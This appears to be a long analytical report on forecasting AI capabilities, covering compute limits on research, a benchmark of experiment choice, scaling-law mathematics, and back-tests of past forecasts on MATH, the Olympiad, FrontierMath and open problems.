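Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that the supply of new methods therefore depends on compute. A method with a steeper slope may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test and show its value only in a large one. A lab that couldn't run large tests would miss a method like the Transformer. A limit on compute would therefore slow the discovery of good methods as well as their use.

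The main counterevidence is that labs with less compute have made important discoveries. In late 2024 DeepSeek introduced or improved several techniques that made training and running models cheaper. It soon released R1, a reasoning model that, according to Epoch AI, matched o1 at what was presumably a fraction of the development cost. Many smaller improvements also help small models about as much as large ones, so labs can find them with small-scale tests. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that reasoning models worked, and knowing that something is possible helps a lab avoid many failed experiments. Together, the evidence suggests that small labs can refine and copy methods, but that finding methods with a steeper scaling slope usually takes a large budget.

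The dispute matters more now that AI models do research. Suppose researchers spend 80% of a project's time waiting for experiments and 20% thinking and programming. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. An AI that chose better experiments, and so needed fewer of them, would save much more time.

### What TasteVal measured

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure how well models choose experiments. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences, and keeps the details secret to avoid contamination. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate AI programmer carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The programmer is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score higher by writing better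 code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each problem. They first got paid time to read up on the field but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The human baseline is the best attempt on each problem, while each model's result is an average over six attempts, so the comparison favours the humans.

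The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final result, regardless of compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. Models now reach a good result much more quickly, but the best result they can reach within the limit has improved more gradually.

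In the transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just luck, while the best humans checked this at the start. An AI-assisted review of 540 model submissions found none with a truly new component, but the reviewers found none among the human submissions either. The lack of new components probably reflects what anyone can invent in 40 hours of computing as much as it reflects the models' abilities.

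### Feedback from AI to AI research

The argument for rapid feedback is that choosing experiments well has the same effect as having more chips. In the project that spends 80% of its time waiting for experiments, instant thinking alone would give a speed-up of 1.25 times, and adding a multiplier of 2.3 would raise it to 2.9 times. Better models would then help build even better ones, with higher multipliers still.

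Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's probability from 51% to 88% that better choice of experiments alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they assume that the recent rate continues and that it holds for all the other skills involved in choosing research.

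They made a similar calculation with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the research, the loop sustained itself under most of that group's assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop sustained itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and never when experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Experimental compute limits this feedback because better judgement makes experiments more productive but doesn't replace them. If a new method shows its value only in a month-long run on thousands of chips, a model with excellent judgement can avoid some of the runs that would fail, but it still needs the run that shows the method works. TasteVal's problems fit on one chip and usually take under ten minutes to score, so the multiplier could be much lower for runs that large. In versions of four problems where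 the model didn't know how its work would be scored, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, and models seem weaker at choosing problems themselves. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its concrete approaches far less well. This test is somewhat unfair to the models, since a good idea that nobody pursued gets no credit.

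A forecast should therefore treat feedback as a separate scenario rather than build it into the efficiency trend, which already includes whatever help AI gave to past research. After one more year, the multiplier would rise from 2.3 to 37 if it kept doubling every three months, but only to 4.2 if it returned to doubling every 14 months.

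## Turning compute into predicted test scores

Predicting a physics test score from projected compute takes two steps. The first is to estimate the model's prediction error from its compute and data, which researchers can do fairly well. The second is to convert that error into a test score, and forecasts of this step are much less accurate.

The usual formula for the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, is

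$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little text. Researchers fit $E$ and the positive constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results of many training runs.

### What ten times the compute buys

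Hoffmann and colleagues, who found the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, also fitted this formula. They got $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, so its predicted loss is

$$1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937$$

Ten times the compute, divided evenly, pays for about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as much text:

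| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| $5.9 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

The last run is slightly larger than Grok 4's. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.9%.

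The exact figures apply only to Hoffmann's data and training method. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the form of the law may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. But slow improvement is typical of all such fits.

### Why loss doesn't determine a score

A loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a physics solution are easy or unimportant. If one token in a 1,000-token solution decides whether a term is positive or negative, raising the model's probability for the right sign from 50% to 99% could make it pass reliably instead of about half the time. Yet this lowers the average loss on the solution by only 0.0007. Slightly better predictions of word choice, such as "thus" or "hence", could lower the loss as much without improving the test score.

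Later training also changes scores without changing the loss, as comparing GPT-4o with o1 showed. The same happened with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Reasoning step by step before answering doesn't lower the loss either, according to OpenAI, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

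The traditional way to get a score anyway is to fit a second curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{score} \approx a\,\sigma\big(b(L - l_0)\big) + c, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest score, $c + a$ is the highest, $l_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $b$ is negative because scores rise as the loss falls. Researchers usually measure the loss $L$ on the benchmark's own questions instead of general text, which removes some irrelevant tokens. But the constants hold for only one family of models on one benchmark. A lab has to train a series of models of different sizes before it can use the method, and outsiders can't do that with GPT or Claude.

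### Using other people's models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided the cost of training new models by collecting published scores for 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They then looked for the few combinations of scores that varied most across the models. One combination, close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which roughly represent reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

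Within each family, these measures of ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If $S_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute and $p_m$ is its score on some harder test, a simplified version of the method is

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} \approx w S_m + b$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, but all families share $w$ and $b$. So a researcher can fit the second equation to every public model at once, including closed models whose compute nobody has published. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough for most purposes.

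This gives a forecaster a good way to predict one test from others. Predicting a future score also requires $\theta_f$, which varies a lot between families, for a family that doesn't exist yet. Ten times the compute raised the general measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT, an earlier Meta family.

Recent frontier models show the same problem. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 had used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP a year earlier, so a single curve of score against compute would have predicted lower scores for the new Claude models than for Grok 4.

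### What a compute budget makes attainable

Another approach is to ask for the best score that a given amount of compute has made possible, and to ignore the many models that fall short of it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, took about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, nearly all for open models that had been through later training. For each benchmark they fitted the score $q$ that only 2% of models with the same pre-training compute exceed:

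$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad z = \log_{10} C$$

In this formula $y_0$ is the floor and $L$ is the height of the curve above it, not the loss. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | Main content | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56.3% |
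| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, the group fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Mathematics was the clear exception, because the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

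This is a weaker test than a forecaster needs. The periods were mostly three months long, and Zhang and colleagues checked only newer models within the compute range they had already fitted, to avoid extrapolating. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points in the share of models below it, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The results support using such a curve for models released in the next few months with compute in the fitted range, but they provide little evidence about a training run with 100 times more compute.

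Models that had only been through pre-training already came close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but were far below the attainable score in mathematics. Physics problems need both recalled knowledge and long mathematical working, so a curve fitted once and never refitted would probably give physics forecasts that are too low.

### How marking hides progress

Scores are hard to predict partly because of how benchmarks turn a model's probabilities into marks. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this process on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with five families of models. They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. On one science benchmark, this number had a correlation above 0.75 with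 training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed options, as the marking software does, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong answer 2%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score would therefore require predicting the probability of every wrong option as well, and nobody has a scaling law for those probabilities.

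The errors partly cancel over a whole benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 3.56 percentage points for logistic scaling laws and 1.99 for a neural network trained on earlier score histories. The logistic laws did worse partly because no single curve fits tasks that variously improve steadily with scale, level off or, in a few cases, get worse.

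### Apparent sudden jumps

A physics problem with a numerical answer has no tempting list of options, but its all-or-nothing marking causes a different distortion. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps and the model must get all of them right:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Grading only the final answers would make models seem barely able to do the problem until an ability suddenly appeared, even though their work on the steps had improved gradually. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a model with a 1% success rate scores zero on a 50-question test about 60% of the time.

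Ruan and colleagues found that several well-known jumps of this kind followed a smooth S-shaped curve once they had enough models to fill in the gaps. They could predict the steep part of the curve from models weaker than the smallest Llama 2. That is reassuring about jumps that appear as models become more capable. But the arrival of reasoning models was a jump over time, caused by a change of method, and finer scoring of tests would not have predicted its date.

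### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

The loss formula has no term for reinforcement learning or for the computation a model uses while answering. The simplest way to spend inference compute is to try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 5%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten attempts and 90% in 45. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct answer, which is easy for a computer program that has to pass tests but often hard for a physical argument.

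Reasoning for longer within one attempt has been more useful. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering without intermediate reasoning, couldn't do even four additions in a single response. R1, the reasoning model built on it, did more than 100, and GPT-5 did more than 2,100.

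More reinforcement learning also raises scores. A complete formula would therefore need separate slopes for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, but labs publish almost none of the data for the last two. Ivanov estimates that when the loss stays fixed, open reasoning models improve about half as fast as their frontier. This is a rough substitute for the missing data, and it hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text instead of code. A forecaster could use the estimate to check whether a projection based on loss leaves out a plausible amount of progress.

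### A forecast by hand

Most forecasters outside the labs extrapolate test scores directly, without predicting the loss first. On a logistic curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by the same factor every year. Suppose the best model scores 20% on a physics test and a new one scores 50% a year later. The odds have risen from $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ to $0.5/0.5 = 1$, a factor of four. At that rate, the odds reach 4 after another year, which is a score of $4/5$, or 80%, and 16 the year after, which is a score of 94%.

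Now suppose that a fifth of the questions have wrong official answers, so a perfect physicist would score 80%. On the remaining questions, the model's scores were $0.2/0.8 = 25\%$ and $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. Its odds of answering correctly rose fivefold, from $1/3$ to $5/3$, and another fivefold increase would bring them to $25/3$ next year. That is 89% of the questions with correct official answers, or 71% of the whole test.

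| Year | Every question sound | One fifth faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the model's odds of answering the sound questions correctly grow fivefold every year, faster than in the other column. But its scores rise much more slowly after the second year and then almost level off, so anyone who read only the scores would conclude that progress had plateaued. This is a realistic mistake, given how many faulty questions reviewers found in the physics benchmarks.

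Even with a perfect answer key, a forecast from two scores is unreliable. On a test of 50 questions, the standard errors are about 6 points for the 20% score and 7 for the 50% score. If the first score was too low by that much and the second too high, the prediction for the next year drops from 80% to 62%. If the errors were reversed, it rises to 91%. The calculation also assumes that whatever raised the odds in the first year will keep raising them at the same rate.

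### The dispute over diminishing returns

Sceptics have argued since 2024 that scaling is "hitting a wall", a phrase that Epoch AI notes has several meanings. The strongest is that the scaling law itself fails, so more compute stops reducing the loss. OpenAI's nearly flat loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 looked a little like this, but the steep fall in 2026 is evidence against it.

The conclusion in the title of Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) seems right, but Raschka would also like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody can tell whether the scaling law held. The curve may have been flat for years just because OpenAI kept its pre-training runs about the same size, and the steep fall could have come from much bigger runs or from better methods.

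A milder claim is that the loss still falls as expected but test scores disappoint. The usual example was GPT-4.5, which many people found underwhelming in early 2025. It scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26 points higher on MATH Level 5. Ten times the compute had recently added 14 and 19 points on those tests, and Epoch AI considers GPT-4.5's gains consistent with that trend. At those rates, both gains correspond to about 25 times the compute, but OpenAI hasn't published how much either model used.

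The complaint about logarithmic returns is harder to answer because it is mostly correct. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of ability, each step takes ten times as much compute as the last. Returns are even worse in the loss formula, where the third tenfold increase reduced the loss half as much as the first. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing spending if nothing else improves.

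Other things besides compute have improved, though. Epoch AI fitted several possible curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. If compute had grown at a constant rate with logarithmic returns, the measures would have followed a straight line. The sceptics were therefore right that larger pre-training runs wouldn't be enough, but progress didn't slow as they had concluded it would.

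The main reply on the value of small gains comes from Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is then

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% reliable per step can complete a 69-step task with a 50% success rate. At 99.9% reliability, it can complete 693 steps with the same success rate. The improvement is less than one point on a test of single steps, which looks like the end of progress, but the model can now do tasks ten times as long.

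Their running-total experiment supports the general idea but not the simplifying assumptions. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, and the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. But accuracy declined along the way, so even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did.

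The formula alone also doesn't turn slow gains in reliability into fast growth in task length. When errors are rare, $H$ is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate. If step errors fell with compute as slowly as the excess loss does in the first table, by about 29% for each factor of ten, tasks would get 1.4 times longer for every tenfold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, tasks would get 25% longer each year, whereas METR's time horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. Better reliability probably explains why modest gains on short tests accompanied large gains on long tasks, but most of that reliability must have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other changes in method. The argument suits a long calculation better than a research project, where an agent can carry out every step correctly and still have chosen the wrong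 approach.

### Abilities that no model yet shows

All these methods need a score above the level of guessing. Suppose every model fails a physics task in all of 168 independent attempts. The true success rate could be as high as 1.8%, and if the odds of success grew fourfold a year, it would reach 50% in about three years. The rate could also be 0.001%, and the same growth would then take more than eight years. Or it could be zero until somebody invents a new method. The results are consistent with all three cases, and they can't be used to estimate the growth rate either.

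Epoch AI acknowledged this limit in *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025. It gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as its example of a task on which scaling had shown little improvement so far. Epoch thought AI might plausibly do this before 2030 but gave no trend line for it, and models were producing such proofs in 2026.

Partial credit can sometimes supply the missing data. If an agent never completes a derivation but gets further each year, forecasters can fit a curve to its progress through the steps and extend it. This works only if the remaining steps are the same kind as those it has already completed. Brown's ten-year guess for general relativity isn't based on such a curve.

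## Checking the method against past forecasts in mathematics

A back-test compares past forecasts with outcomes that are now known. Mathematics suits this better than any other science because people have published dated forecasts about AI in mathematics since 2021, and it is usually clear whether a model's answer or proof is right. Physics has no such record yet because most of its benchmarks are too new or too faulty.

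### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students that are not multiple choice. Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley released it in 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%. At least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. That August, Steinhardt hired professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best score each June from 2022 to 2025. They expected 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly high for 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on June 30, 2022.

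| Date | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% (Hypermind, 2021) | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | slightly above 69.6% (Steinhardt, 2022) | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% (Hypermind, 2021) | about 95%, already in September 2024 |

The Hypermind forecasts implied that the odds of a correct answer would double every year. The odds actually grew about sixfold a year until September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% and the benchmark was close to saturation. This growth was very uneven, with a 14-fold rise in the first eleven months and only a 2.3-fold rise in the following year. A forecaster who expected another jump like Minerva's would have predicted 93% for June 2023, which was much too high.

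Forecasters in 2021 had almost no trend to extend, because the only published scores were near zero and came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, neither of which had reasoned step by step. Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the best score in 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for that year, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the miss.

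The size of the error also depended on luck. Google published Minerva's score on the day the first forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the official best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

For 2023, Steinhardt made his own forecast by listing possible improvements, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the outcome was at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements on his list happened. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH that year but were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt's two good results are weak evidence that an expert who studies a bad miss can correct for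 it.

### Gold at the Olympiad

In late 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities as 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records across many subjects. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

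A standard way to score the probability $p$ that a forecast gave to something that then happened is to compute its surprise, $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. A probability of one half gives one bit of surprise, and each further halving adds another bit.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | at most 2.6 bits |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
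| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

All of them were too low, but the exam also suited the models. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems out of six. The 2025 contest had only one, which was among the hardest since 2000 (Epoch AI, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, 2025). The models solved the other five. Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and none did. He had also pointed out that the models were fairly likely to get an easy exam in one of the four years. If the 2025 exam had been more typical, he might well have won the bet, even with equally capable models.

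Christiano also wrote that there was "~no trend to extrapolate" for the Olympiad, so the result is weak evidence about how well trend lines work. It is better evidence about how people forecast without one. They gave a low probability to something nobody had yet come close to, although four years was a long time in such a fast-moving field.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a harder test that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians, and a computer can check the answers. Tiers 1–3 contain 295 problems of up to expert level. Tier 4 has 43 exceptionally difficult ones, some of which can take a specialist weeks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) forecast that models could solve benchmarks like FrontierMath "as early as 2027". It fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time, without using compute.

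The models reached the forecast level earlier than predicted. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. About five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It also scored 87% on Tiers 1–3. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Tier 4 score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

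Epoch's forecast was therefore at least a few months too slow. A few months is a small error compared with the ones on MATH, but the phrase "as early as" doesn't show how much later Epoch's central estimate was.

Some of the rise in scores came from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so the earlier scores of 13% and 38% aren't directly comparable with the later ones. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, but this is less of a concern because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI couldn't see.

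FrontierMath also shows how much a trend line depends on its first point. In late 2024 the best score on the main test was 2%, until OpenAI's o3 reached 24% that December. A year later the best score was 40.7%. Measured from 2%, the odds of success had grown about 34-fold, and a forecaster extending that trend would have predicted a score of 90% by autumn 2026. Measured from 24%, just weeks later, the odds had only about doubled, and the same method would have predicted 90% in 2029. The first forecast was close to right because its trend included the jump to reasoning models, which the second left out, and 2026 brought another large jump.

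### New theorems

Epoch's 2025 report had no trend line for original proofs, only the view that AI might plausibly produce them before 2030. Epoch was more confident about formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. It expected AI to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs by 2030.

AI did both within about a year. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured a limit, and an AI system found a counterexample. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts this among the significant contributions AI had made on its own by July 2026. In August OpenAI announced results on ten long-standing problems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the computation to find the solutions cost about $2,000 in total.

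On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results came with complete formal proofs, so Epoch's forecast of how AI would help by 2030 was already out of date. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. One result concerned a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of that result as "complete science fiction", according to a quote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

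On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) had described it as a problem that hardly anyone was working on. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected one in 2035. Their forecast was off by about nine years.

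Solving a single famous problem could be a fluke, so a count of solved problems is better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, mostly during the wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. An optimistic forecast based on that record would have predicted two in six months, too low by a factor of 16. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

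Epoch's remark about theorems is hard to score because Epoch called the outcome "plausible" before 2030 without giving a probability. The remark was right in the weak sense that the outcome did occur before 2030. But a reader who planned around Epoch's more confident forecasts, of an assistant that checks calculations and fills in proof sketches, would have been badly unprepared for 2026. Epoch also expected new mathematics to take years to affect applied work, and that has held so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some eventually.

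### Forecasts that were too fast

A review of past forecasts can easily include too many cases where AI did better than expected, because people remember and write about surprises. They rarely write about a theorem that a model was unlikely to prove and didn't. Some forecasts have also predicted progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years, and they were wrong by decades.

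Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. In March 2025, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the best FrontierMath score that year was 64.7% (shown beside Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, 2022), but the outcome was 40.7%. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, was much closer, at 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses that survey, whose respondents overestimated progress on fixing software bugs but underestimated it on operating a computer and on cybersecurity.

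The clearest way to compare these errors is to divide the odds implied by the outcome by the odds implied by the forecast, because raw percentages understate a miss near 100%.

| Benchmark and date | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast odds were |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 times too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 57.1% | 68% | 1.6 times too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 64.7% | 40.7% | 2.7 times too high |
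| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7 times too high |
| OSWorld, computer use, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 times too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 82% | 2.8 times too low |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, end of 2026 (Manifold) | about 68% | 98% by September | 23 times too low |

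The last row is the median in May 2026 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The median of the eight errors is an underestimate by a factor of about 1.7, or less than four months of progress at the rate the odds rose on MATH. The two worst pessimistic forecasts were off by factors of 7 and 23, while the worst optimistic one was off by a factor of 2.7.

The sample is small, and the rows aren't independent, since four come from one survey and two from another group of forecasters. The respondents to the AI Digest survey were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even they didn't overestimate the speed of progress on average.

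Failures also matter when forecasting single problems, because a forecast that AI would not solve a given named problem would usually have been right. In August 2026 Understanding AI reported that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch's collection of open problems, and that OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without success. OpenAI's 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, so its model made no reportable progress on about nine in ten.

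### Trend lines against expert judgement

The best-known comparison comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions and found that individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

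That result is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both simple rules do well on those. The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results on four AI questions (MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and Olympiad gold). Experts, who knew the field better, came closer with 24.6%, but that was still much too low.

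Some of the superforecasters' errors came from old information. In their first forecasts, made around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% on MATH in 2024, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but many seem to have started from a score of about 7%. The first remedy is therefore to look up the latest result.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a better test of a trend line, because by spring 2026 there were scores in the middle of the range. Scores rose from GPT-5 Pro's 13% to GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in about five months, which multiplied the odds of success by 4.1. Two more periods of the same growth in the odds would bring the score to 91% by the end of December. In May, bettors on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, the same as in February.

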